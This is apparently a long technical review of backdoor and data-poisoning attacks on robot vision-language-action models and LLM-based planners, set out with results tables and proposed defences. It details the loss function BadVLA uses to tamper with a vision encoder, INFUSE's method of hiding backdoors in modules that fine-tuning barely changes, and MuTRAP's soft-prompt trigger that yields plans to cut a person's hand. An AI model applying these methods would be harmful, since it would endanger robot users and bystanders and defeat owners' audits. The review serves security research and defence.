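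Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned the two-billion-weight version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on LIBERO and built three new scenes in that simulator. In the kitchen scenes, the dangerous actions were putting oil or cardboard packaging on a stove and putting metal objects on a plate meant for the microwave. In the third scene, the arm had to keep weapons out of a gift box. Each scene had three dangerous objects. For each object they made five altered inputs and generated four videos from each. The attack success rate here is the share of videos in which the arm performs the dangerous action, averaged over the nine objects:

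| Camera position | Vague prompt | Specific prompt | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unfamiliar | 41.7% | 26.1% | 1.1% |
| Familiar | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

A vague prompt names the toy train, for instance, while a specific one also gives its colours. Although the unfamiliar camera position was very close to the one in the training data, it made the attack more successful for all nine objects when the prompts were vague. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that a world model is easiest to manipulate when it is uncertain about the task or the scene. A developer can write more specific prompts, but the supplier chooses the objects, the room and the camera position, and can deliberately make all of them unfamiliar.

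The evidence about unfamiliar scenes is weaker than the evidence about cameras. With vague prompts and the unfamiliar camera, the attack succeeded in 57% of videos of the gift box, which is unlike anything in LIBERO, and in 34% of videos of the kitchen scenes. With specific prompts and the familiar camera, it succeeded slightly more often in the microwave scene (8%) than with the gift box (5%). The choice of object mattered more than the scene. In the most favourable setting, the attack succeeded in 100% of videos for a gun but 20% for a bomb, and in 90% for a cereal box but 5% for oil. Small objects such as forks seem harder to exploit. In LIBERO's stove recordings, the arm always picks up a skillet or a moka pot, and the model often generated one of those movements even when the researchers openly asked for the dangerous one.

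Each object's rate in a given setting comes from 20 videos, but videos from the same altered input are not independent, so small differences between objects mean little.

### From an unsafe video to an unsafe robot

The researchers judged the videos by eye, partly because many successful attacks looked odd. In nearly all the successful videos with a cheese grater, the grater first turned into a harmless item, such as a steak, and the arm then reached for that item. The researchers counted these videos as successes because the real object would still be a grater, and the same movements would pick it up.

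That is correct if a robot only repeats the movements. But a VLA trains on pairs of images and movements, and in these videos most of the reaching movement is paired with images of a steak, so the VLA might just learn to pick up steaks. A real grater would not turn into a steak, and it is hard to predict what the robot would do. The success rates in the table may therefore overstate how many of the videos would teach dangerous behaviour.

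Rathbun and colleagues intended to train a VLA on the videos but found the data too poor. Objects appeared from nowhere or stuck to the gripper in impossible ways, and the inverse dynamics model made large errors in the new scenes. They therefore present the VLA result as a proof of concept. For the untested step, they argue that a VLA copies unsafe demonstrations in its training data, as GoBA had shown. But GoBA's demonstrations were accurate recordings by human operators. Its success also depended heavily on the number of demonstrations, and most of the frames that Rathbun and colleagues altered did not produce the intended action.

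Even when an attack failed, the model sometimes invented a new scene or made the requested object appear in the gripper, and a robot trained on such videos would probably perform poorly. Rathbun and colleagues do not report how often these errors occurred.

Since then, Jiang and colleagues have shown that data from Cosmos-Predict 2.5 can train a VLA for a real arm, so poor data quality is no longer a general obstacle. However, they needed a strict filter, which would probably also reject many of the attacker's videos.

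### Making only one action work

The second attack, Visual Transition Hijacking, targets action-conditioned world models. The attacker alters a starting image that contains the trigger object so that the model predicts a sensible future if the learning agent chooses the attacker's target action, but an incoherent one if the agent chooses a clearly different action. The agent can't reach its goal when the predictions are incoherent, so it learns to choose the target action whenever the trigger is in view.

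The attacker never touches the reward. In the main experiment it was

reward = min( 0, best distance so far − new distance ) + bonus for reaching the goal

where distance means how far the predicted state is from the goal, measured in the world model's own features. Suppose the agent's best distance so far is 4. After the attacker's action the model predicts normally, the distance stays at 4 and the agent loses nothing. After another action the prediction collapses to something at distance 9, and the reward is −5. The collapse therefore works as a penalty. Developers already know that a policy trained purely inside a world model can exploit the model's errors, as *ReCal-VLA* (2026) notes. This attack creates errors that make the attacker's action the best choice.

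Rathbun and colleagues tested the whole chain on DINO-WM, a world model with 500 million weights that predicts image features instead of images. They altered 5% of the starting states and used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train agents from scratch on a simple task, navigating past a wall to a goal, with five random seeds. They then tested the agents in the task's ordinary simulator. When the trigger was visible, poisoned agents took actions close to the attacker's chosen one much more often than agents trained without poisoning, and a poisoned agent would run into the bottom right corner instead of heading for the goal. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents solved the task as well as the unpoisoned ones. The unpoisoned agents also saw the trigger in the test, so its unfamiliarity does not explain the difference.

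This is a full backdoor, but in an agent much simpler than a robot arm. Other world models may also be harder to attack. The original method failed on r2Dreamer because that model produced a believable future even from an image of pure noise. The researchers had to target the model's estimate of future reward as well, and to poison 25% of the data. With the trigger present, the agent's average deviation from the attacker's action then fell from 0.49 to 0.08 on a pole-balancing task and from 1.41 to 0.51 on a reaching task. The agent's normal performance did not decline.

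For the action-conditioned version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, they measured only the predictions. Starting from real robot recordings, they compared the videos generated from clean and altered frames. The difference shrank steadily as the chosen action approached the attacker's. This confirms that the damage depends on the action, but not that it is large enough to affect what an agent learns. *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) gives separate evidence that nearly invisible image changes can make such models' predictions collapse. That attack works whatever the user does next, so it would not favour one action over the others.

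A VLA might also react differently from the PPO agents. Those agents began with no skills and tried many actions, so they had many opportunities to learn that the attacker's action worked. A pretrained VLA already strongly favors certain actions and may rarely try the attacker's.

### Checking the generated data

A developer who inspects only the source recordings will miss both attacks, so the generated data needs its own checks. The safety filters that come with Cosmos-Predict 2.5 let through direct requests such as "pick up the handgun" and flagged none of the hijacked videos, even when objects appeared from nowhere.

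Several other checks exist, mostly for improving data quality. Nobody has tested them against these attacks, so the table shows what one would expect from how they work:

| What the generated video shows | Does it match the prompt? | Is it physically plausible? | Do the actions match the video? | Does a replay complete the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm openly takes the dangerous object | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches |
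| Dangerous object turns into the requested one | May miss | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Scene changes or breaks down | Often catches | Catches | May catch | Catches |
| Arm completes the task but moves unsafely | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses, unless it also tests for safety |

A vision-language model can check whether the video matches the prompt. Rathbun and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on ten videos per object, all showing the arm picking up the dangerous object. It labelled two thirds of them correctly, including every oil and cardboard video but only one of the ten fork videos. Better judges are now available. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared automatic instruction-following scores with human ratings of 800 generated videos. The correlation was 0.34 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for a model they had trained for the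 purpose. All these judges were less reliable on physical plausibility, where the best correlation was 0.65.

Specialised measurements do better there. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni et al., 2026) tracks objects through a video and flags any that appear, vanish, duplicate or change shape. When one video contains an object that appears, vanishes or duplicates and another does not, its check gives the faulty video the higher score about 96% of the time. The figure for changes of shape is 88%, so the check should expose a grater that turns into a steak.

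Ordinary generated videos have the same faults. Human annotators found objects appearing, vanishing or duplicating in 16% of Cosmos 2.5's videos, objects changing shape in 29%, and a deformed robot in 92% of those they could assess. A developer who rejected every video with any fault would have almost none left. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of an attack, although the developer can discard the video without knowing whether it was poisoned. The checks also flagged 8% to 18% of real recordings, depending on the type of fault.

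Comparing the actions with the video can detect wrong action labels. Kim, Jang and colleagues replay the estimated movements in a simulator and test whether the simulated arm moves like the arm in the video. Of 27 realistic videos with wrong action labels, this method rejected 70%, while a filter that used only the video rejected 4%. But if a hijacked video shows the arm picking up a bomb and the labels describe that movement correctly, the video passes.

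Jiang and colleagues use the strictest check. They rebuild each scene in a simulator, replay the movements there and keep only the attempts that complete the task. In the simulator, a grater can't turn into a steak, and putting the bomb in the box doesn't count as delivering the train. The check is useful even without an attacker. When half of the training data had failed the replay, π0.5's average success rate fell from 55% to 24%. However, the check requires a simulated copy of every scene, and it can miss poisoned data if success is defined too loosely. If the test checks only whether the train is in the box, an attempt that also puts the bomb there will pass.

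None of this is easy to apply to action-conditioned models, which leave no finished videos to filter. A developer could instead start the model from a supplied frame, give it the operator's recorded actions, and compare its prediction with the rest of the recording. The two should differ widely on a hijacked frame, unless the recorded action happens to be close to the attacker's. *ReCal-VLA* describes an existing method, MERL, that replays actions in a similar way and gives imagined data less weight when the predictions are poor. MERL deals with ordinary errors, and an average over all the data could easily hide a problem in 5% of the starting frames, so a developer checking for attacks would have to test each starting frame separately.

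## A training provider that tampers with the vision encoder

Checks on recordings and generated videos help developers who run their own training, but some users pay an outside company to do it. A dishonest provider can plant a backdoor even if every demonstration it receives is clean. *BadVLA*, released in May 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, describes the first backdoor attack designed for VLAs. The attack changes how the model represents an image, not which movements it learns to imitate. In simulation, a backdoored OpenVLA failed almost every task when a coloured block, a mug or a stick was in view.

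### What the provider controls

The customer sends demonstrations to the provider and gets back trained weights. *BadVLA* assumes that the provider knows the model's architecture and pretrained weights, which is plausible because the base models are public. The provider controls the data, the loss and the optimisation, but not the delivered robot.

Because of this last limit, it is unclear who would present the trigger. The provider needs either an accomplice on site or an object so common that the customer will eventually put it on the table. But if the trigger is a common object such as a mug, the customer will soon return the robot because it fails whenever a mug is nearby. The researchers suggest that the model learns the idea of the trigger object rather than its exact pixels. If so, mugs of other colours might also set off the backdoor, but the researchers did not test any look-alikes.

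A rogue employee or an intruder on the provider's computers seems a more likely attacker than the company itself, and either could have the same access as the company.

### Separating triggered images from ordinary ones

The provider starts with a pretrained VLA and keeps an unaltered copy as a reference. In the separation stage, it trains only the perception part of the model, which supplies the backbone with image features. Each image appears in two versions, one as recorded and one with the trigger added. The loss is

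loss = average of ‖ h(x) − h₀(x) ‖² − α × average of ‖ h(x + trigger) − h(x) ‖²

where x is an ordinary image, h(x) its features in the model under training, h₀(x) its features in the reference copy, and α a positive weight. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images close to the reference. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as adding the trigger moves the features further from those of the same image without it.

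In an invented example with only two features and α = 0.5, the ordinary image starts with the features (1.00, 0.00), the same as in the reference, and the triggered image starts with (0.98, 0.20). The first term is zero and the squared distance in the second term is about 0.04, so the loss is −0.02. After training, the ordinary image has the features (1.00, 0.10) and the triggered image has (0.10, 1.00). The first term has risen to 0.01, but the squared distance has grown to 1.62, so the loss has fallen to −0.80. Training has barely changed the ordinary image's features but has turned the triggered image's features in a very different direction.

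A similar change occurred in the real model. The cosine similarity between triggered and ordinary features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

Because the loss contains no actions, the provider doesn't need recordings of a robot misbehaving and can add the trigger to the customer's own images. An audit of the customer's dataset would find nothing wrong.

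On OpenVLA, the separation stage changes only the projector, which links the vision encoder to the backbone, so a customer who compared only the encoder with the published version would miss the tampering. On SpatialVLA, the stage changes both the encoder and the projector.

### Why the robot then fails

In the clean-training stage, the provider freezes the perception part and trains the remaining layers on ordinary demonstrations. These layers learn which movements go with the features of ordinary images. They never receive the features of a triggered image, so they are not trained to respond to those features in any particular way.

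The network still has to output a movement, just as a curve fitted to measurements between 0 and 10 degrees also gives a value at 80 degrees. But the measurements provide very little evidence about whether that value is right. An untampered VLA usually works with an unfamiliar mug in the scene because the mug changes the scene's features only slightly. The separation stage makes that change large, and the movements become erratic.

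In the plotted examples, the arm starts on a nearly normal path, then drifts as its errors build up and misses the object. Even if the trigger is in view from the first image, the correct instruction, along with correct joint positions in models that take them as input, may be enough to get the first movements roughly right.

The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. The figures are averages over four LIBERO suites, and the attack success rate (ASR) follows *BadVLA*'s own formula, which lowers the score of an attack that damages normal performance:

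| Version | Success without trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked model | 96.7% | – |
| Full attack | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| No term to separate triggered images | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| No term to preserve ordinary features | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| No clean-training stage | 0% | 0% |

Without the term that preserves ordinary features, the ASR is lower only because normal performance suffered. The ASR formula implies that the robot still failed every triggered task. The last row shows that the separation stage damages ordinary features much more than its loss is supposed to allow. A model straight from that stage cannot complete any task, so the provider has to repair it with clean training before delivering it.

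### Results in simulation

For the main experiment, the researchers used a block of pixels drawn on the image, a red mug and a red stick as triggers. The table again gives averages over four LIBERO suites:

| Trigger | Unattacked, no trigger | Attacked, no trigger | Attacked, with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.3% | 97.8% |
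| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.0% | 1.3% | 96.1% |

In ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and suite, the robot failed every triggered task. In the other two, it completed 5% of them. Without the trigger, the attacked model's success rate was never more than five percentage points below the unattacked model's.

The researchers also showed the triggers to the unattacked model, a control missing from the State Backdoor and SilentDrift experiments. The model still completed at least 93.3% of its tasks on every suite, so almost all of the attacked model's failures come from the backdoor rather than from the mug or the stick itself.

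The success rates in this experiment are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 rollouts per setting. A difference of five percentage points would then be three rollouts, too few to distinguish a small loss of skill from chance. An owner would be even less likely to notice such a loss.

The researchers call the models variants of OpenVLA, but the models' normal success rates of 95% to 98% are far above the original OpenVLA's average of 76.5%. These rates match those of OpenVLA-OFT, so the results probably apply to that later version.

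The second model, SpatialVLA, controlled a simulated Google robot in three tasks. With the trigger present, it failed every time. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 70% of attempts at each task, the same as the unattacked model on two tasks and ten points lower on picking up a drink can. The percentages are all multiples of ten, so each may come from only ten rollouts, and the ten-point drop could be one additional failure.

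### Trigger size, position and image quality

The researchers varied the size of the trigger from 1% to 10% of the image. The smallest worked somewhat less reliably than the others but still caused many failures. Placing the trigger in the centre, at the top left or at the bottom right made almost no difference.

This looks like an advantage over DropVLA's dot, which stopped working when Xu and colleagues moved it to the centre of the image, but *BadVLA* does not state whether the trigger was moved after training or a new model was trained for each position. Only moving it after training would show that the backdoor still works when the trigger object appears in an unexpected place.

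Compressing or blurring an image can destroy a trigger that consists of tiny pixel changes. A mug survives both. The researchers tested JPEG compression and random noise, with these averages at the strongest settings:

| Treatment of the camera image | Success without trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 20% | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| Random noise, strongest level | 91.3% | 94.1% |

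Noise slightly reduced the robot's ordinary skill but left the backdoor intact, so the small declines in ASR do not mean that the treatments protected the robot. On three of the four suites, the ASR equals the attacked model's normal success rate divided by the unattacked model's, which is possible only if every triggered rollout failed. On the fourth, the formula's cap hides the exact figure.

These results are for visible triggers, although *BadVLA* describes the attack as using imperceptible ones. Filtering the image might work better against a faint pattern.

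### Tests by other researchers

Li and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast for their AttackVLA benchmark. Each model's average failure rate on LIBERO was at least 98.75% with a pixel patch as the trigger and at least 98.05% with a red mug. The attack is therefore reproducible and also works on a model that neither original experiment covered.

They define the attack success rate (ASR) as 1 minus the success rate with the trigger present, and they warn that it also counts failures that the trigger didn't cause. In their results for SpatialVLA on LIBERO's longest tasks, BadVLA had an ASR of 100%, but SpatialVLA models with another backdoor, BackdoorVLA, completed only 14% to 23% of the tasks without any trigger. A model that weak would have an ASR of around 80% even if the trigger had no effect.

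Huang and colleagues found a weaker effect. They measured how often each model failed its task with the trigger object present, with and without the attack. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows what share of the unattacked model's successes the attack removed:

| Model | Unattacked model fails | BadVLA model fails | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32.3% | 91.2% | 87% |
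| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.8% | 75.9% | 74% |
| π0 | 8.7% | 72.4% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 5.9% | 66.7% | 65% |

These failure rates are still serious, but well below the original 96% to 98%. The original OpenVLA looks the most vulnerable in the raw figures partly because it often fails anyway. The models, trigger objects and training differ between the studies, so it is hard to say what caused the gap.

The attack seems to be most reliable when the trigger stands out clearly from the scene and always looks the same. It was much weaker with the subtler triggers that An and colleagues tried, and on Guo and colleagues' real arm. The original experiments were all in simulation, where a mug looks much the same in every rollout.

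### Failure without control

BadVLA's attacker cannot choose what the robot does. The training separates the encoder's representations of triggered images from those of ordinary ones but never links them to a particular movement. The arm might miss a cup, knock it over or drift away from it, and the attack success rate counts all of these alike. The paper acknowledges that it did not study targeted attacks or the severity of the harm.

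Making the robot fail may be enough for sabotage, since a production line that stops for no apparent reason costs money. The attack by Huang and colleagues is better suited to a provider that wants a particular result. It assumes similar control over training and makes the robot carry out a task the attacker chooses, but it needs a few demonstrations of that task, whereas BadVLA needs none. BadVLA therefore suits a provider that wants to leave no trace in the data and does not care how the robot fails.

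### Why the simpler attacks collapsed

*BadVLA* compares its method with two simpler ones. The first, data poisoning, adds the trigger to some images, pairs them with random movements and mixes them with clean examples. The second, model poisoning, changes the loss so that the trigger pushes each movement towards an extreme value. Both produced models that completed none of their tasks, with or without the trigger, in all 24 combinations of method, trigger and suite. The researchers take this as evidence that conventional poisoning does not work on VLAs.

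Later experiments contradict that conclusion. DropVLA's poisoned models kept working normally and still dropped objects on cue. When Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the data using BackdoorVLA, their OpenVLA models averaged 88% to 92% on normal tasks, depending on the trigger. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data using their versions of GoBA and BackdoorVLA, average scores on normal tasks ranged from 68% to 91% across models. The original OpenVLA scored lowest, and it was also the weakest of the four models without an attack.

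Part of the difference may come from the random movements, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments these lowered normal success by only about 15 points. A model should also be able to detect whether a block of pixels is present and work normally when it is absent. Total failure in every setting looks more like a fault in the training setup, or very poor tuning, than a general property of VLAs.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, offer another explanation. Ordinary and triggered images look almost the same but require different movements, so their gradients push the shared weights in opposing directions (average cosine about −0.4).

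This conflict can explain why a model fails to learn a backdoor, but it is a less convincing explanation for the loss of all normal ability. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, poisoning with a visible trigger alone left normal success at 88.1%, while the attack succeeded in only 3.2% of cases. Huang and colleagues measured a milder conflict, with an average cosine of −0.10, when clean and poisoned data shared one adapter. That model still completed 89.2% of its normal tasks and learned the backdoor.

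BadVLA avoids the conflict by training on the two goals in separate stages. The separation stage doesn't train the model on movements, and the clean-training stage uses no triggered images. Because the comparisons failed, the experiment cannot show how much better BadVLA performs than a competent poisoning attack. The failures don't cast doubt on BadVLA's own results, which other researchers have partly reproduced.

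### What a customer could check

Neither clean training data nor a normal test of the finished robot protects against this. A customer could tell the provider to leave the vision encoder and projector unchanged, then compare them with the published base model. Any difference would show that the provider had broken the agreement. The robot may be less capable as a result, since freezing the encoder lowered OpenVLA's success considerably in its developers' tests. If the customer allows these parts to train, legitimate fine-tuning also changes them, so a difference would not be evidence of tampering.

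Further training on clean data, outside the provider's control, could weaken the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that BadVLA's average attack success rate on LIBERO was only 31.7% after such training, although the original BadVLA experiments suggested that the backdoor survives it. The customer could also detect the trigger while the robot runs, because it causes a large shift in the model's features, but only if they can read the model's internal values and know what those look like in ordinary scenes.

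## Downloaded models and adapters that stay compromised after fine-tuning

Many users don't use a training provider, but download a published base model and fine-tune it on their own clean recordings. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold a backdoor, so it might also remove the backdoor. Earlier results are mixed. Training on clean examples after the poisoned ones nearly erased the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' language models, but FlowHijack still made more than half of triggered tasks fail after 10,000 steps of clean training.

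INFUSE, a February 2026 attack by Zhou and colleagues (a different team from GoBA's), is designed to survive fine-tuning. It finds the parts of a VLA that fine-tuning hardly changes and puts the backdoor there. In simulation, the attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning averaged between 85.9% and 95.3%, depending on the model. The attacker must control the base model's weights before users download them, but needs no access to anyone's recordings, training or robot.

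### Which modules change in fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on four LIBERO suites and on recordings from a real robot, then compared each module before and after. They used three measures:

weight change = average of | new weight − old weight |

importance-weighted change = average of | new weight − old weight | × √F

activation shift = 1 − CKA( old activations, new activations )

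F is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, so it is large when a small change in that weight would change the loss a lot. Suppose two weights both move by 0.001, and F is 4 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The first contributes 0.002, which is 20 times the second's 0.0001.

The activation shift measures changes in a module's activations (its internal outputs) rather than its weights. The researchers run the same inputs through the old and new versions and compare the activations using a similarity score called CKA. The score is 1 if both versions have the same pattern of similarity between inputs, even when the individual numbers differ.

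The attacker puts the three measures on a common scale and averages them, then selects modules, starting with the most stable, until they account for a fixed share of the total importance-weighted change.

The weights of the vision encoder, the projector and the backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head and the small network that reads the joint positions. This is plausible because the pretrained parts already extract useful features from images and text, while the action head has to learn the movements for each new task.

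The ratio can mislead because it compares the average change per weight. For example, if seven billion weights each moved by 0.000001, the total change would be the same as if seven million weights each moved by 0.001. A backbone could therefore change a good deal in total while each weight barely moves. The activation shift is a useful check on this, and the best evidence is whether the backdoor still works after fine-tuning.

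### Why a backdoor in a stable module persists

Suppose that one feature inside the backbone has the value 1 when a blue mug is in view and 0 otherwise, and that a weight w passes this feature on to the next layer. In training, the gradient for w is

gradient = error signal from later layers × value of the feature

If the user's recordings never show the mug, the feature is always 0, so the gradient for w is also 0 and w keeps its value however long the training lasts. In a real network, many features respond partly to the mug and partly to other objects, so clean training does change w somewhat. How much it changes depends on the module, so it has to be measured.

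The action head's weights help produce every movement in the user's recordings, so every example changes them. Clean training is likely to overwrite a backdoor in them. A user whose robot has different joints might even replace the whole head.

The attacker in INFUSE therefore freezes the action head and the joint-position network and trains only the stable modules, on a mix of clean and poisoned demonstrations. The attack is even easier when the user freezes the vision encoder or trains only an adapter, because both leave tampered weights unchanged.

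Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for their attack, ATAAT, which stores the backdoor in weights that new tasks rarely use. They expect later training to leave those weights mostly unchanged, but they infer this from the attack's design and report no measurement of it.

Zhou and colleagues did test their explanation. They planted the backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA and then fine-tuned each version on clean data. The figures are averages over four LIBERO suites, and the ASR follows *BadVLA*'s formula:

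| Where the attacker planted the backdoor | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable modules | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| Whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Changeable modules | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

The difference between the top two rows is surprising because the stable modules hold nearly all of the model's weights. Training the whole model adds little more than the action head and the joint-position network, yet it cuts the ASR by more than half. This is probably because changing the head is the easiest way to change a movement, so training stores much of the backdoor there and the user's fine-tuning then removes it. Freezing the head forces the backdoor into the rest of the network.

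The 10.8% for changeable modules overstates how much of the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, which removed practically all of it. The ASR formula compares the triggered success rate with that of an unattacked model, so it counts a general loss of skill as an effect of the trigger. On the object suite, the robot succeeded slightly more often with the trigger (77.5%) than without it (76.0%), but the formula still gives an ASR of 15.3%.

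### Results on three models and a real arm

For the simulated tests, Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor while training on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks. They then fine-tuned each model on clean recordings of other tasks:

| Model and test | Unattacked model | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
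| π0.5, four LIBERO suites | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, four SimplerEnv tasks | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, three tasks on a Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

The same clean fine-tuning largely removed two simpler attacks from OpenVLA. Afterwards, an attack that paired a fixed image patch with a wrong action had an ASR of 7.8%, and one that pushed movements towards extreme values had an ASR of 27.4%.

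The SpatialVLA test involved the largest change between the attacker's training and the user's. The user's data came from Bridge, a collection of recordings from another type of robot, so the backdoor's survival does not depend on the two datasets being similar. But the unattacked model succeeded in under 30% of attempts at three of the four tasks, so the clearest evidence comes from the fourth, putting an aubergine in a basket, where success fell from 96% to zero when the trigger appeared.

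The real-robot result also rests on few successes, as the unattacked model completed only 29.3% of its trials. For picking up an object and putting it in a box, the ASR of 88.9% reflects a fall in success from 18% to 2%. The per-task success rates are all whole percentages, which would fit 100 trials per task. If so, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but one more success with the trigger would have lowered this ASR by almost six points. Across all tasks, the trigger raised the arm's failure rate from about 72% to 95%.

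These ASR figures count every failed task as a success for the attacker, so they do not show whether, after clean training, the robot still makes the specific movements the attacker chose for the poisoned demonstrations. In a plotted example, the user's fine-tuning moved the arm's path partway back to normal, but the arm still went clearly off course. The attacker may therefore lose precise control while the robot continues to fail.

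In Huang and colleagues' tests, a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's chosen task in 86.4% of triggered rollouts before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Success on normal tasks also fell. At least in this attack, a whole planted task can evidently survive a fair amount of clean training.

### Does BadVLA survive clean fine-tuning?

*BadVLA* reported that its backdoor persists when a user fine-tunes the model for new tasks. But Zhou and colleagues found that the backdoor's average attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was only 31.7% on OpenVLA, 45.2% on π0.5, 39.4% on SpatialVLA and 36.6% on the Franka arm.

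In the original test, the researchers planted the backdoor in a model trained on one LIBERO suite and then fine-tuned it on another, repeating this for all twelve pairs of suites. The ASR ranged from 71.2% to 100% and averaged 93%. The lowest figure reflects the model's 70% success rate on normal tasks, which reduces the ASR under the formula, rather than a weaker backdoor. In ten of the twelve pairs, the figures imply that the robot failed every triggered rollout. In the other two, the exact result can't be determined because of the formula's cap.

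The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Original test of BadVLA | Zhou and colleagues' test of BadVLA on OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's training data | One suite of ten tasks | LIBERO-90 |
| User's training data | Another suite of ten tasks | Each of four suites |
| Average success without trigger, after fine-tuning | 91% | 87% |
| Success with trigger, after fine-tuning | 0% in at least ten of twelve cases | 54% to 68% |

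The most important difference may be which weights the user trained. On OpenVLA, BadVLA's backdoor is in the projector. BadVLA does not say whether the projector was frozen during the simulated user's fine-tuning. If it was, the tampered weights could not change, so the test gives little evidence of whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning by an ordinary user, who has no reason to freeze the projector.

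Retraining the projector does not fully explain the gap either. Zhou and colleagues list the projector among the stable modules, so a backdoor there should survive quite well. The kind of backdoor probably matters as well as its location. INFUSE trains the network to produce wrong movements when the trigger appears. BadVLA only makes the features of triggered images unusual, and a small change to the projector might bring them close enough to normal for the robot to work again.

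The trigger may also have affected the result. The original test probably used a drawn block of pixels, because its normal success rates match those from BadVLA's experiment with that trigger. A block should be easier to recognise than an object.

BadVLA's results vary by model even within Zhou and colleagues' experiments. On LIBERO's goal suite, its ASR after clean fine-tuning was still 72.5% on π0.5, not far below INFUSE's 82.8%, but it was 22.9% on OpenVLA. Much of that 22.9% came from a general loss of skill, since OpenVLA completed 75.5% of tasks without the trigger and 67.8% with it.

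To settle most of the dispute, someone could fine-tune one BadVLA model twice on the same clean data, once with the projector frozen and once with it unfrozen, and measure the similarity between triggered and ordinary features each time. Until that is done, it would be unsafe to rely on clean fine-tuning to remove BadVLA. The evidence that clean fine-tuning fails is stronger for INFUSE than for BadVLA.

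### Compression, noise and resetting modules

Zhou and colleagues also tested three defences on the fine-tuned OpenVLA model. The table shows the strongest setting of each:

| Defence | Success without trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| JPEG compression, quality 20% | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Random noise | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Resetting 20% of modules | 93.2% | 90.4% |

Compression lowered the ASR most, but roughly half of that decline reflects poorer performance on normal tasks.

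Resetting some of the modules also had little effect, even though the backdoor is in the weights. A user who resets the modules that changed most during fine-tuning will tend to miss the backdoor, which is in the stable ones. Resetting a module to its values in the downloaded file restores the attacker's weights, so the user would need a clean copy of the base model. Anyone who has one could start again from that copy.

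Zhou and colleagues suggest that future defences might look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This would be difficult, because in their own measurements the encoder and the backbone hardly change in an untampered model either. Signing the model file would let users detect changes made after release, but not tampering by the publisher or an intruder before signing.

### How a language planner differs from a VLA

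Some robots use a large language model as a planner, which Gong and colleagues define as the module that turns an instruction and the robot's observations into a high-level plan. For example, a request to make coffee might produce a plan such as "walk to the kitchen, find the cup, pick up the cup". A separate policy then converts each step into movements, whereas a VLA does both the planning and the control.

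A backdoored planner only has to name the wrong steps, because the robot's ordinary skills then carry them out, whereas a backdoored VLA has to produce every movement itself. But a person or a program can read the planner's output before the robot moves, while a VLA outputs a stream of numbers that reveals much less about what the robot is about to do.

Developers often adapt a planner by adding a small file of trained values, called an adapter, to an unchanged language model. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists adapters, vision-language models and robot software toolkits among the frequent targets of supply-chain attacks. A backdoor in an adapter is easier to remove than INFUSE's, because deleting the adapter restores the original model. This no longer works if someone has merged the adapter into the model's weights and kept no clean copy of the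 model.

### MuTRAP: a backdoor in the robot's prompt

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University built such an attack for planners that run on a shared server. They assume that the attacker cannot change the server's language model. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors that the system places before the written request to adapt the general model to the robot's tasks. The attacker hides the backdoor in the soft prompt by supplying the training data or tampering with the training.

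Each soft prompt in these experiments had 64 vectors. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, that is about 262,000 numbers, compared with seven billion weights in the language model. Someone inspecting the server's model would find nothing wrong.

The researchers trained soft prompts for seven language models on 5,000 household plans, some of them poisoned. When a trigger word appeared in the request, the plan for a kitchen robot was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a person's hand. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 97.3% and 100%. ASR here is the share of malicious steps that appear in the plan, so a plan with only the first two steps scores 67%, even though a harmless cooking plan might also contain them. This partial credit makes little difference when the averages are so high.

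These figures are for written plans, not completed actions. The researchers also demonstrated a malicious plan on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand, but did not report a success rate.

When no trigger was present, the plans were about as good as before. In a household simulator, average success on six tasks rose slightly for all five models tested, for example from 68.8% to 70.7% for Llama 2. Success rates on individual tasks changed far more. Llama 2's success at using a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner who tested only one task could easily get the wrong impression, although ordinary retraining might cause similar swings.

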